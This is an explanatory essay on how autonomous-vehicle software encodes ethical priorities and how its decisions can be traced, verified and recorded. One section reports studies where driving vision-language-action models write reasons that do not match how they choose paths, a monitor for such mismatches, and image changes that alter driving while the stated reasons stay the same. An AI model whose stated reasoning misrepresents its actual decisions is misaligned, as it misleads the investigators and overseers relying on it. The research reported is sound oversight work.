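Δv = M ÷ (m + M) × √(v² + V² − 2vV cos α)

Here m and v are the mass and speed of the road user whose harm the planner is estimating, M and V are those of the other party, and α is the collision angle. If a 1,500 kg car travelling at 10 metres per second hits a standing pedestrian who weighs 75 kg, her speed changes by 9.5 metres per second and the car's by only 0.5. A second formula converts the change into a harm score between 0 and 1:

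H = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c₂))

The researchers fitted the constants to US crash records so that H reflects the probability of a serious injury. They used separate versions for people in vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. The value of c₂ depends on the area of impact. A path's risk to each road user is the highest value of probability times harm at any moment along the path.

The planner then sorts the paths into four levels of validity, partly by checking whether each path stays within a maximum acceptable risk. It always chooses from the highest level that contains a path, so it will stay behind a cyclist if overtaking would exceed the limit. Among valid paths, it minimises a weighted sum of risk, lost time and discomfort. If no path is valid, it considers only risk. The planner therefore ranks the levels lexicographically and uses a cost function to choose within each level.

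The risk part of the cost function combines four principles:

risk cost = w₁B + w₂E + w₃M − w₁R

- **B** is the average risk across all road users.
- **E** is the average difference in risk between pairs of road users.
- **M** is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power of at least 1.
- **R** adds up each road user's risk multiplied by their share of responsibility, from 0 to just under 1.

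The exponent in M reduces the influence of very unlikely disasters. A possible harm of 0.6 would far outweigh everyday risks of one in ten thousand, but raising it to the tenth power reduces it to about 0.006.

The equality term, E, can make the planner choose a path that is worse for someone and better for nobody. In the earlier example, hitting the parked car gives the pedestrian a risk of 0.05 and the occupant a risk of 0.04. With equal weights, B is 0.045 and E is 0.01, for a total of 0.055. If another path raised the occupant's risk to 0.05 without helping the pedestrian, B would be 0.05 and E would be 0, for a total of 0.05. If the paths were otherwise equal, the planner would choose the second, which has the lower total. Philosophers call this problem the levelling-down objection to equality. Geisslinger and colleagues used equal weights in their tests, but a small enough weight on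 E would avoid this result here.

The responsibility term, R, reduces protection for people who create danger, for example by stepping in front of a vehicle because they know it will stop. It also assigns every motor vehicle a small share of responsibility because of its mass, and depends on who had room to avoid the crash. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge that software may not be able to distinguish a careless pedestrian from one running for his life.

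They say that using the same weight for B and R stops the planner from raising a responsible person's risk for no benefit. But the printed formulas divide only B by the number of road users. With four road users, someone with a responsibility of 0.5 would add a quarter of their risk to B and half of it to R, so raising their risk would lower the combined cost of these two terms. Dividing R by the same number would fix this.

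The researchers compared their planner with a selfish one, which minimised only the autonomous vehicle's risk, and a standard one that ignored risk. They ran all three in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded from real traffic and others designed to be dangerous. They left out responsibility because the simulated road users did not react to the vehicle.

Among the 100 highest risks for each group, the ethical planner exposed the autonomous vehicle to about as much risk as the selfish planner did, but it exposed other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists, to much less. The simulated crashes mostly showed the same pattern, except that the two planners caused similar harm to pedestrians and cyclists. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this exception to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of crashes. The crash results matter because the risk comparison relies on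 the same kind of estimate that the ethical planner was designed to reduce.

*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) argues that minimising risk from the autonomous vehicle's perspective does not necessarily reduce it for everyone else, and proposes a planner that can switch between road users' perspectives. Geisslinger and colleagues calculate a separate risk for each road user, but for people outside the vehicle they count only collisions with the vehicle. A path that made a cyclist swerve towards a lorry could therefore look safe for the cyclist.

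### A separate layer of rules

A separate layer lets engineers change the ethical setting without redesigning the planner. In an early proposal, *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, Goodall (2014) suggested introducing ethical software in three phases as the technology improved.

In the first phase, the vehicle would follow published rules that most people accept, such as preferring property damage to injury and injury to death, and protecting vulnerable road users first. If two manoeuvres led to similar injuries, a safety score would decide between them. If the rules conflicted or did not cover a situation, the vehicle would brake and try to evade the danger.

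In the second phase, a neural network would learn from people's ethical ratings of simulated and recorded crashes, and the original rules would limit what it could do. In the third, the software would also explain its decisions in ordinary language. Goodall wrote that the software for the second phase did not yet exist. Waymo now uses a similar structure that combines learned driving with a separate check, though the company has not described training its system on ethical ratings of crashes.

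Millan Blanquel built the rule-based layer for her simulations as a belief-desire-intention agent, a program that stores its goals, its current plan and facts about its surroundings. The agent runs separately from the simulated car, which sends it the numbers of people and the types of objects nearby. It first tries to brake. If there is too little time, it can steer left, steer right or continue straight ahead.

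The agent doesn't calculate all eight ethical concerns one by one. It compares the numbers of people, checks which directions would avoid pedestrians, and gives each direction a severity score:

severity score = crash severity + priority score

The priority score depends on what the vehicle cannot avoid: 0.4 for pedestrians, 0.3 for other vehicles, 0.2 for animals and 0.1 for objects. Crash severity comes from US figures on deaths in each type of crash. The inputs do not identify children, so the concern about children in the vehicle cannot affect the outcome.

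Using deaths in this way confuses how common a crash is with how dangerous it is. The thesis gives a head-on collision a severity of 0.010 and a rear-end collision 0.072, although a head-on crash at the same speeds is usually much worse. The simulation logs record 0.072 for the head-on crash, so the program does not match the published table.

Millan Blanquel ran the five settings in four scenarios, with the car travelling at 14 metres per second (50 km/h). The settings produced only two patterns of behaviour:

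| Scenario | Utilitarian and egoist | Distributive justice, Kantian and altruist |
|---|---|---|
| I: pedestrian ahead, free lane on the left | Swerves left and avoids everyone | Swerves left and avoids everyone |
| II: pedestrian ahead, another to the right, oncoming lorry on the left | Continues and hits one pedestrian | Swerves left and hits the lorry |
| IIIA: two pedestrians ahead, one occupant | Swerves right and hits a parked car | Swerves right and hits a parked car |
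| IIIB: one pedestrian ahead, two occupants | Continues and hits the pedestrian | Swerves right and hits a parked car |

Millan Blanquel concludes that the agent follows each theory's priorities. She attributes the identical outcomes to the small number of manoeuvres and argues that the reasoning can differ even when the manoeuvre is the same. This is true, but some of the reasoning does not match the rankings either.

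The utilitarian result in scenario IIIB is the clearest problem. The agent puts the occupants first because there are two of them, so it hits the pedestrian, which the thesis assumes is fatal. A utilitarian would choose the alternative of hitting a parked car, which has a crash severity of 0.012, compared with 0.17 for a pedestrian.

The distributive justice setting should first minimize the damage to any one person, then the number of people involved. In the logs, however, the agent adds the number of people to the severity score. The severity score is always below 1, so a difference of one person outweighs any difference in severity. In scenario II, turning right has a lower severity score than turning left (0.35 compared with 0.372), but the agent turns left because that involves two people instead of three.

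Millan Blanquel also tried multiplying crash severity by the priority score in the utilitarian setting, and the manoeuvres stayed the same. This is weak evidence that the formula doesn't matter, because comparing the numbers had already determined the priority in some scenarios.

The simulated vehicle had one camera and one radar, both facing forward, and the tests left out uncertainty. The agent also has no command for braking and steering together, which Goodall says is often better than braking alone at highway speeds. The simulations show that a separate program can apply different settings and control a simulated car, but not that the settings represent the theories correctly.

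### Training a network on human judgements

A third option is to let people judge examples and train a network on their answers. Mbrice, Ali and colleagues tested this in *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method also used to train chatbots. When braking could not prevent a collision, their network would override the main driving software and choose whether to continue, swerve left or swerve right.

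The researchers wrote 200 collision scenarios and converted each into 40 numbers, such as the vehicle's speed and the number of pedestrians in each direction. They used 160 scenarios for training and 40 for testing. Each scenario had a utilitarian label, meaning the action that would hit the fewest pedestrians, and a Kantian label, which was always to continue straight ahead.

Two people with no formal training in these theories then compared pairs of actions and chose the more ethical one. A reward model learned to give higher scores to the actions they preferred:

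probability of preferring A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores one point more than B, for example, the model predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. The network trained on a reward that gave 70% of the weight to these learned scores and 30% to basic safety requirements.

Designers can also add a written priority to the reward as a large penalty. Mbrice and colleagues included an optional penalty of 100 points for swerving into a pedestrian and limited the learned scores to between −3 and 3. With the penalty on, avoiding such a swerve would outweigh anything the raters preferred. They left the penalty off by default, so the network didn't have the firm ethical limits that Goodall wanted for his second phase.

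After two million training steps, the network matched the utilitarian label in 17 of the 40 test scenarios (42.5%). Always swerving left would have matched half of the labels in the full set. In about half of the scenarios, the network chose self-sacrifice, which the raters had tended to reward, over minimising casualties. When the researchers removed human feedback and trained the network directly on a reward for the intended behaviour, accuracy peaked at 90.3% during training. That peak is not directly comparable with the test result, but training accuracy with human feedback had levelled off near 50%.

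Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the network learned ethics as people practise it, not as philosophers define it. The comparison suggests that the human feedback caused the problem, because the same kind of network did learn the utilitarian labels. But the researchers acknowledge that two raters cannot show what people in general prefer. The test set is also small, so the 95% confidence interval for the accuracy is wide, from about 29% to 58%.

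Other details make self-sacrifice a doubtful explanation. The trained network never swerved left, although this was the most common correct answer. A preference for sacrificing occupants would not explain why it avoided only one side. The researchers report that the reward model fitted noise in the feedback. The utilitarian labels count only pedestrians, so a swerve that killed the occupants but hit the fewest pedestrians would have counted as correct.

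The Kantian network learned to continue every time. Mbrice and colleagues treat this only as a check that the training worked, since a program that always continued would get every answer right without using any information about the scenario.

### What has run on a real vehicle

Of these designs, only the Stanford controllers have driven a real vehicle:

| Design | Where the priorities enter | How far testing has gone |
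|---|---|---|
| Thornton's steering and crossing controllers | Constraints and costs in the planner | Experimental vehicle |
| Geisslinger and colleagues' planner | Validity levels and costs in the planner | 2,000 simulated scenarios |
| Millan Blanquel's agent | Separate layer | Four simulated scenarios |
| Mbrice and colleagues' network | Training reward | 200 scenarios stored as numbers, with no driving simulation |
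| Goodall's phased plan | Written rules, then a network within them | Proposal only |

Rulebooks came closer to commercial use, since nuTonomy's production software contained about 15 rules. Thornton's experiments covered lane-keeping around an obstruction and speed at a crossing, which shows that engineers can test how a vehicle balances safety, law and mobility without staging a choice between killing one person and killing another.

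### Obstacles outside the simulator

A ranking by type of object is less reliable when software cannot identify an object with certainty, as in the Tempe crash. If a planner uses only the most likely label, it treats an object with a 60% chance of being a road sign and a 40% chance of being a pedestrian as a sign. The planner could then hit the object to avoid a parked car. Keeping both probabilities would prevent this, but the planner would need a rule for how much risk to a possible pedestrian justifies hitting the car.

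Injury is even harder to predict. Goodall describes a bus that veers into an autonomous vehicle's lane on a bridge. The vehicle can drive off the bridge, hit the bus head-on, or try to squeeze past. Squeezing past avoids a crash if the bus returns to its lane but causes a worse one if it does not. Suppose the head-on crash has a harm score of 0.4 and the worse crash 0.8. Squeezing past then has the lower expected harm only if the bus is more than 50% likely to return. A small error in that probability can change which manoeuvre the vehicle chooses, even if everyone agrees on the ranking.

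More accurate harm predictions can also conflict with equal treatment. Goodall cites an analysis of US crash data in which a 70-year-old driver was three times as likely to die as a 20-year-old in the same collision, and a woman was 28% more likely to die than a man of similar age. Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately leave age and sex out of their harm estimates. This makes the estimates less accurate for individuals, but it prevents the planner from steering towards people because they are more likely to survive.

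The number of people in other vehicles is often unknown as well. Geisslinger and colleagues' formulas assign one risk to each road user, so a full bus counts the same as a car with only a driver. Vehicles could share passenger numbers, but this would leave out older cars, and a manufacturer or owner could gain protection by reporting more passengers than were on board.

The vehicle has to make all these estimates in a fraction of a second, because at 14 metres per second it travels 1.4 metres every tenth of a second. A planner that checks 400 paths against 15 road users at 30 moments along each path needs 180,000 collision estimates in every cycle. Geisslinger and colleagues use a harm formula simple enough to calculate while driving, since a more detailed crash model could produce a result too late for the car to swerve.

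End-to-end networks have no separate planner in which to put constraints or costs. Engineers can instead change the training rewards or add an independent check, but a check that rejects the network's path needs another path to replace it. If the only alternative is to brake in lane, the vehicle cannot follow a ranking that favours swerving.

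## Whether the vehicle's reasoning can be traced

After a crash, people will want to know why the vehicle acted as it did. The ranking may have selected the manoeuvre, a safety check may have forced it, or the software may never have detected the person the vehicle hit. A trace is a record of the inputs, predictions and rules that led to a decision, and it can show which of these happened if it is detailed enough.

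### What a trace should contain

A useful trace contains:

- every object the software detected, with the labels it considered and their probabilities
- the manoeuvres it compared, including those it rejected
- the risk it predicted for each person under each manoeuvre
- the ranking in force, and how each manoeuvre scored on each item
- the rule that settled the choice, and what the vehicle then did

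An engineer needs all of this to reproduce the decision. A crash investigator also needs the original sensor data, to check whether the labels were right. A court may care most about who set the ranking, while an injured person may want a short explanation. *Ethics in Social Autonomous Robots* (Alaieri, 2018) similarly relates the need for transparency and explanations to the people who legislate for, create, deploy and use robots. The thesis distinguishes between disclosure, transparency and explanation. For example, a company could disclose its log files without explaining the decision to the person its vehicle hit.

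In the earlier example of a pedestrian stepping out, a strict ranking that puts other road users first selects the barrier. The trace could look like this:

| Step | Entry |
|---|---|
| Detected | Pedestrian ahead, barrier, empty parked car, one occupant |
| Manoeuvres | A: brake in lane; B: swerve into the barrier; C: swerve into the parked car |
| Risk to the pedestrian | A 0.40, B 0.02, C 0.05 |
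| Risk to the occupant | A 0.01, B 0.15, C 0.04 |
| Rule 1: least risk to other road users | Keep B, discard A and C |
| Rule 2: least risk to occupants | Not needed |
| Decision | B, settled by rule 1 |

A vehicle's choice is easier to explain under a ranking than under a weighted sum, because one rule settles it. The explanation can be a single sentence, such as "the vehicle hit the barrier because that was safest for the pedestrian." Under a weighted sum, every term contributes to the total, so an accurate explanation has to include the weights.

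### A correct trace of a wrong decision

Now suppose that the software mistakes the pedestrian for a cardboard box. The ranking and the manoeuvres are the same, but the rest of the trace changes:

| Step | Entry |
|---|---|
| Detected | Box ahead, barrier, empty parked car, one occupant |
| Risk to people outside | A 0, B 0, C 0 |
| Risk to the occupant | A 0.01, B 0.15, C 0.04 |
| Rule 1: least risk to other road users | All three tie, keep all |
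| Rule 2: least risk to occupants | Keep A, discard B and C |
| Decision | A, settled by rule 2 |

The vehicle brakes in lane and hits the pedestrian. The software applied both rules correctly, so someone who checked only its logic would find no fault. The trace does not record the pedestrian, so an investigator could discover her only from the camera and lidar data or other evidence, such as a witness.

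A useful trace also includes the labels that the software rejected. Suppose the software gave "box" a probability of 90% and "pedestrian" 10%. If the planner had kept both, the risks to a person outside would have been 0.040 for A, 0.002 for B and 0.005 for C, and the strict ranking would have selected B. A trace that stored only the chosen label would not show this. The trace should also record the probability below which the planner ignores a label, because that cut-off can affect which manoeuvre is chosen as much as the ranking does.

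### Proving that software follows its ranking

A trace covers one decision after the vehicle has made it, while formal verification uses mathematical logic to check in advance that a program meets a stated requirement. Dennis, Fisher, Slavkovik and Webster applied formal verification to an unmanned aircraft in a 2016 article, *Formal Verification of Ethical Choices in Autonomous Systems*.

In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) restate the definitions from that article. An ethical principle identifies something that would be unethical for the software to cause or allow. An ethical policy is a set of principles ranked by how bad it would be to violate each, with ties allowed. The aircraft's policy ranked harm to people as worst, then harm to animals, damage to the aircraft and damage to other property.

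The full rule for comparing plans appears in a precursor to the article by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*. The aircraft normally follows plans that comply with the rules of the air. If it has no suitable plan, or its plan fails, the software requests new ones from a separate planner, which lists the concerns that each plan might violate. The software then compares the plans:

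1. It finds the most serious concern that each plan might violate. The plan whose worst violation is less serious wins.
2. If the worst violations are equally serious, the plan with fewer violations at that level wins.
3. If the plans are still tied, it compares them at the next level down, and so on.

This is a lexicographic rule that counts violations instead of measuring risks. In one scenario, the aircraft is low on fuel and has three places to land. A higher number means a more serious violation:

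| Landing site | Concerns the landing might violate |
|---|---|
| Field with overhead power lines | Critical infrastructure (4), objects on the ground (3), low-flying rule (2), own aircraft (1) |
| Field with people in it | People (5), low-flying rule (2) |
| Empty public road | Critical infrastructure (4), low-flying rule (2) |

The aircraft lands on the road. The field with people loses because only landing there might violate a concern of rank 5. The other two sites tie at rank 4, and the field with power lines then loses because of the objects on the ground.

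The rule depends only on whether a plan might violate a concern, not on how badly, so a field with one person in it counts the same as a field with a hundred. If a car used this rule with the aircraft's four concerns, all three manoeuvres in the pedestrian example would tie on the top-ranked concern, because each risks harming a person. The car would then brake in lane, because the other two manoeuvres also damage property, even though braking is by far the most dangerous for the pedestrian.

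Dennis and colleagues verified the software by model checking, in which a program explores every possible run of a model and tests whether a stated property always holds. In the scenario they checked, another aircraft flies head-on towards the unmanned aircraft and may copy its evasive turns. The rules of the air require a right turn. If that fails, the software can select a left turn (a rank 2 violation), a return to base (rank 4, because of the collision risk) or an emergency landing (ranks 2, 3 and 4). It selects the left turn first and then the return to base.

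The model let the other aircraft appear or disappear at any point. The check proved that whenever the chosen plan violated a concern, every plan the software had not yet tried violated one at least as serious. Each property took 21 to 25 seconds to verify and involved 54 states of the model. Dennis and Fisher report a similar check of an emergency landing, covering every combination of available sites. One of the sites was an empty field where landing would violate nothing, and the aircraft landed on the road only if that field was not available.

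The researchers proved that the software chooses the least unethical option given its beliefs, meaning the facts stored in the program. If the planner fails to list the people in a field, the aircraft can land on them without contradicting the proof. The same would be true of a car that mistook a pedestrian for a box.

The ranking can also be wrong. In a third scenario, the unmanned aircraft's brakes fail on a runway. It can turn left into the runway lights, turn right towards a member of staff, or continue into an aircraft with people aboard. In the text, hitting that aircraft is the worst violation, but the printed program lists the four ranks in reverse. Under the rule for comparing plans, the unmanned aircraft would then go straight into the other one. The researchers report that it turned left, so the reversed order is probably a mistake in the listing. A model check would catch such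 a mistake only if someone had written down the expected order separately from the program's list.

Dennis and colleagues left open whether their method would work for larger systems, and they used a fixed set of plans for each scenario instead of a working planner. Verifying a car that compares hundreds of paths, each with its own risk estimates, is a much larger problem than verifying a model with 54 states. But engineers could still verify the small part of the software that applies the ranking.

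### Ranked principles as explanations

Proofs about the software's beliefs do not help much when those beliefs are uncertain. *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* (Baum, Hermanns and Speith, 2019) proposes a decision method that accounts for this uncertainty and produces the material for an explanation as it runs.

In their example, a hospital robot must either answer a patient's request or recharge its battery, without knowing whether the patient wants a glass of water or needs resuscitation. The robot has a ranked list of moral principles, with ties allowed. Each principle has a condition, such as "the request is urgent", and specifies which options are permissible when the condition holds. If the robot knew everything, the highest-ranked principle that applied would determine the permissible options, and the robot would choose the most useful one.

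Since it does not know everything, it works through the possible situations:

1. For each situation and each principle that applies in it, the robot constructs an argument for the options that the principle permits. The argument's strength is the probability of the situation multiplied by a weight, which is larger for higher-ranked principles.
2. It adds up the strengths of the arguments for each option.
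3. It adds a score for how useful the option is for the robot's ordinary tasks, and chooses the option with the highest total.

The robot stores the arguments and their connections as a graph. Anyone who has the graph can repeat the calculation.

The method could be applied to the object that is 10% likely to be a pedestrian. Suppose the vehicle can only brake in lane (A) or hit the parked car (C), and the two are equally useful. With invented weights of 100 for protecting other road users and 5 for protecting occupants, the graph contains three arguments:

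| Situation | Principle | Supports | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian (0.1) | Protect other road users (100) | C | 10 |
| Pedestrian (0.1) | Protect occupants (5) | A | 0.5 |
| Box (0.9) | Protect occupants (5) | A | 4.5 |

C wins by 10 to 5. The explanation would be that the vehicle swerved because the object had a 10% chance of being a person, and protecting people outside the vehicle has twenty times the weight of protecting occupants. If the chance were below 5%, the vehicle would brake.

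A lower-ranked principle can therefore outweigh a higher-ranked one, which a strict ranking never allows. Baum and colleagues accept that this means nobody can guarantee that the robot will always attempt a rescue when there is the smallest hope. They write that the system may not be verifiably ethical but that its behaviour is always "justifiable". That word is too strong, because if someone had set the weight for other road users at 1 instead of 100, the graph would be just as complete, and the vehicle would brake even if it were certain that the object was a pedestrian.

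The method also needs a way to limit the number of situations, since ten uncertain yes-or-no facts produce 1,024. Baum and colleagues left this for later work, along with how to turn a graph into an explanation people can use. The hospital robot is a worked example on paper, and they did not test the method on a vehicle.

They also warn about systems in which a neural network makes the decision and another program reconstructs the arguments for it afterwards. The reconstruction may sound reasonable but have little to do with how the network decided.

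### Symbolic and learned systems

The aircraft and the hospital robot are both symbolic systems, in which people write the facts, goals and rules in a form they can read. Gros, Kester and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing ethical challenges in automated vehicles*, compare such systems with learned ones:

| | Symbolic system | Learned system |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for a decision | People can read the rules and facts used | Spread across a very large number of learned values |
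| Correcting a mistake | Change the rule | Retrain, with possible side effects on other behaviour |
| Recognising objects in images | Poor | Very good |
| Main cost | Experts must write and maintain the rules | Needs very large amounts of data |

Gros and colleagues argue that a learned system's opacity makes its mistakes hard for a company to explain in court and hard to learn from. They accept that opacity matters less when a human supervises the system, as with a lane-keeping assistant. They consider transparency essential in an autonomous vehicle because nobody is ready to correct the software.

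Gros and colleagues also doubt that purely learned systems can safely handle unfamiliar traffic. Waymo's safety record since then shows that a vehicle that relies heavily on learned models can drive very safely, although Waymo adds a separate check. The argument about transparency still holds, because a low crash rate does not explain why any particular crash happened.

One recommended design is a hybrid, in which neural networks recognise objects and predict movements while a symbolic layer plans the path and applies an explicit ethical goal. This would let people read the ranking of values but not trace the whole decision, because the networks would still do the recognising. If a network mistakes a pedestrian for a box, the symbolic layer works correctly on the wrong information, and people cannot read the network to trace the mistake.

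### Driving models that explain themselves

Some learned systems now produce their own explanations. A vision-language-action model takes in camera images, generates a short text about the scene and what the vehicle should do, and outputs a path. For example, it might generate an explanation that the vehicle will slow down because a pedestrian is entering the crosswalk. This explanation is a trace of the vehicle's reasoning only if the pedestrian actually caused the vehicle to slow down.

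Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish two properties of the reasoning text a driving model writes. The text is functional if writing it improves the driving, and faithful if it reflects how the model chose the path. In their example, a fallen tree blocks the lane, and the model writes that it is changing lanes because of the tree. If the text is faithful, removing the tree from the image should make the vehicle go straight on.

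Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested four models by editing their text and checking whether the path changed. In one test they deleted the text. In another they rewrote the decision, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right". They subtracted the change caused by a harmless paraphrase, then compared the result with the change when they blanked out the cameras. They also checked whether the unedited path ended up on the side that the text had stated:

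| Model | Effect of deleting the text, relative to blank cameras | Effect of rewriting the decision, relative to blank cameras | Path ended on the stated side |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 19% | 8% | 187 of 202 |
| ORION | 7% | About 0% | Too few cases |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 7% | 15% | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | About 0% | 19% | 71 of 155 |

AutoVLA's text accurately describes its path but is a poor guide to what caused it. The path went to the side stated in the text in 93% of cases, but rewriting the stated decision changed the path less than deleting the text did. The text and the path can agree because the model derives both from the same images. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of these systems, describes designs in which the path does not explicitly depend on the text. An investigator therefore cannot conclude that a stated reason caused a manoeuvre just because the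 two match.

The results for Alpamayo-1.5, an open model from NVIDIA, are almost the reverse. Its path depends more on what the text says, but the side stated in the text matched the path less than half the time. Manalu and colleagues conclude that the link between text and driving is weak, which may be slightly too harsh for this model. Blanking the cameras is an extreme comparison, and rewriting the decision still moved the end of the path about 2.1 metres more than a paraphrase did, enough to put a car in another lane. Comparing sides may also exaggerate the mismatch, since a car that nudges left on a right-hand bend can still end up to the right of where it started.

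Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, judged the same model's manoeuvres by hand, taking the scene into account. They collected 150 pairs, each with a text and a path, from simulated drives and found 50 of the texts unreliable. In 43 of these, the scene did not support the stated reason. One text cited a vehicle directly ahead, but that vehicle was in the next lane. For 26 of the 100 reliable texts, the path did not match the stated manoeuvre.

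When the text was reliable, paths that did not follow it were also unsafe more often (7 of 26) than paths that did (2 of 74). Yu and colleagues built a monitor to detect mismatches between text and path while the vehicle is driving. It worked better when it could compare the path with the lanes on a map, but it still raised many false alarms. The researchers chose scenes to cover a wide range of situations, so their percentages do not show how often the model makes these mistakes in ordinary traffic.

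Yu and colleagues also report that in another test, VLADriveBench, Alpamayo 1.5's text influenced its driving, while ORION's did not. This fits the difference Manalu found between the two models. Some models' explanations are therefore part of what causes their driving decisions, but none of these studies shows that the explanation is the whole cause.

Tests that change the images instead of the text also find gaps between a model's stated reasons and its driving. Manalu and colleagues digitally removed the object that a model had given as its reason. The model's new text consistently stopped mentioning the object, but its new path did not always match that text. According to *Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026), small changes to the images can alter Alpamayo-R1's driving enough to cause collisions while its stated reasons stay the same, so an investigator who read only those reasons could not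 distinguish a crash from a safe drive.

Training can improve the explanations. Foutter and colleagues trained a second model to score whether an explanation fits the scene, whether each step follows from the last and whether the path carries out the stated plan. They rewarded a driving model for high scores. Its faithfulness score was 4% higher than with the best existing method for aligning text and driving, and 18% higher than with training only on the accuracy of the path. In scenes altered to contain rare hazards, it responded 1.6 times as well as an existing leading model.

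A faithful explanation must be consistent, but consistency does not prove that an explanation is faithful, because a model can write consistent text while computing its path in another way. The evidence so far also concerns reasons for ordinary manoeuvres, not rankings of ethical concerns. If a model wrote that it had put the pedestrian first, researchers could test this by changing the text to put the occupant first and checking whether the vehicle took a different path.

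### What the law requires vehicles to record

Laws on data recording ask for much less than a full trace. The table compares four of them using the case of the pedestrian mistaken for a box:

| Rule | What it covers | Could the data reveal the pedestrian? | Could the data reveal the ranking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 | Times of events such as switching the system on or off, takeover requests and emergency manoeuvres | No | No |
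| German act of 2021 | Position, speed, acceleration, weather, software version, commands from outside and other items | No | Only if the manufacturer has kept that version of the software |
| California Vehicle Code | Sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision | Probably | No |
| US federal rule on event data recorders | Physical measurements around a crash, such as speed and braking, if the vehicle has a recorder | No | No |

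The German act requires data storage during accidents, near misses, and unplanned swerves or lane changes. Records of these maneuvers are useful for studying ethical choices, because a successful swerve may shift danger to someone else without causing a crash. California's rule is the most useful for finding out whether the software missed a pedestrian, because it preserves what the sensors measured before the software labelled it.

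None of the four explicitly requires a record of the manoeuvres the planner rejected, the risks it predicted or the rule that settled the choice. Without a legal requirement, a detailed reconstruction of a crash depends on what the manufacturer chose to log. Investigators could reconstruct the Tempe crash in detail because the test vehicle's logs recorded the software's changing classifications.

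Roboticists have designed an "ethical black box" that logs how a robot's ethical layer works so that people can examine it later. A law could require one in vehicles, but it would have to limit who may access the recordings, because a taxi's cameras also film people who have nothing to do with a crash.

### Traceable and justified decisions

A decision is traceable if people can follow it from the inputs to the manoeuvre. To be justified, it also needs rules that people have good reason to accept and inputs that were reasonable to rely on. A vehicle that correctly identifies the pedestrian but ranks its occupants first will make the selfish choice and brake in lane. That decision would be fully traceable but very hard to defend. Conversely, a network's safe swerve around a child may be the right manoeuvre even if nobody can explain how the network chose it.

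Dennis and Fisher describe a case in which reasonable-looking rules led to a terrible decision. They programmed a simulated smart home with the principle of double effect, which forbids using a bad consequence as a means to a good one. When a fire broke out at night, the system was supposed to turn on the lights and evacuate the house. The programmers had given having the lights on a small negative value because it uses electricity. The lights therefore counted as a bad consequence used as a means to get people out safely, so the principle ruled out the evacuation.

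The program had applied the principle correctly. Dennis and Fisher argue that many people would have approved the rules without noticing the problem, so approval by the people affected is not enough. They recommend also testing the rules on cases where the right answer is clear, such as evacuating a burning house. A trace would help repair the rules by showing that the cost of electricity had prevented the rescue. But it would not determine what the rule should be, and the researchers who built the system could not agree on a solution.

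The result can also depend on how someone describes the action to the software. *Automated Kantian Ethics* (Singh, 2022) uses a theorem prover, a program that constructs logical proofs, to judge actions by Kant's rule that a principle must be one everyone could act on. The program can list the facts behind each verdict. It prohibits lying in general but permits lying to a murderer who asks where his victim is, only if the description presents the murderer as a liar too.

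A vehicle's manoeuvre can have several true descriptions. "Swerve to avoid a pedestrian" and "swerve towards a cyclist" may refer to the same movement, and a program could permit it under the first description and prohibit it under the second. The proof of either conclusion would be valid, so the trace needs to include the description the software used.
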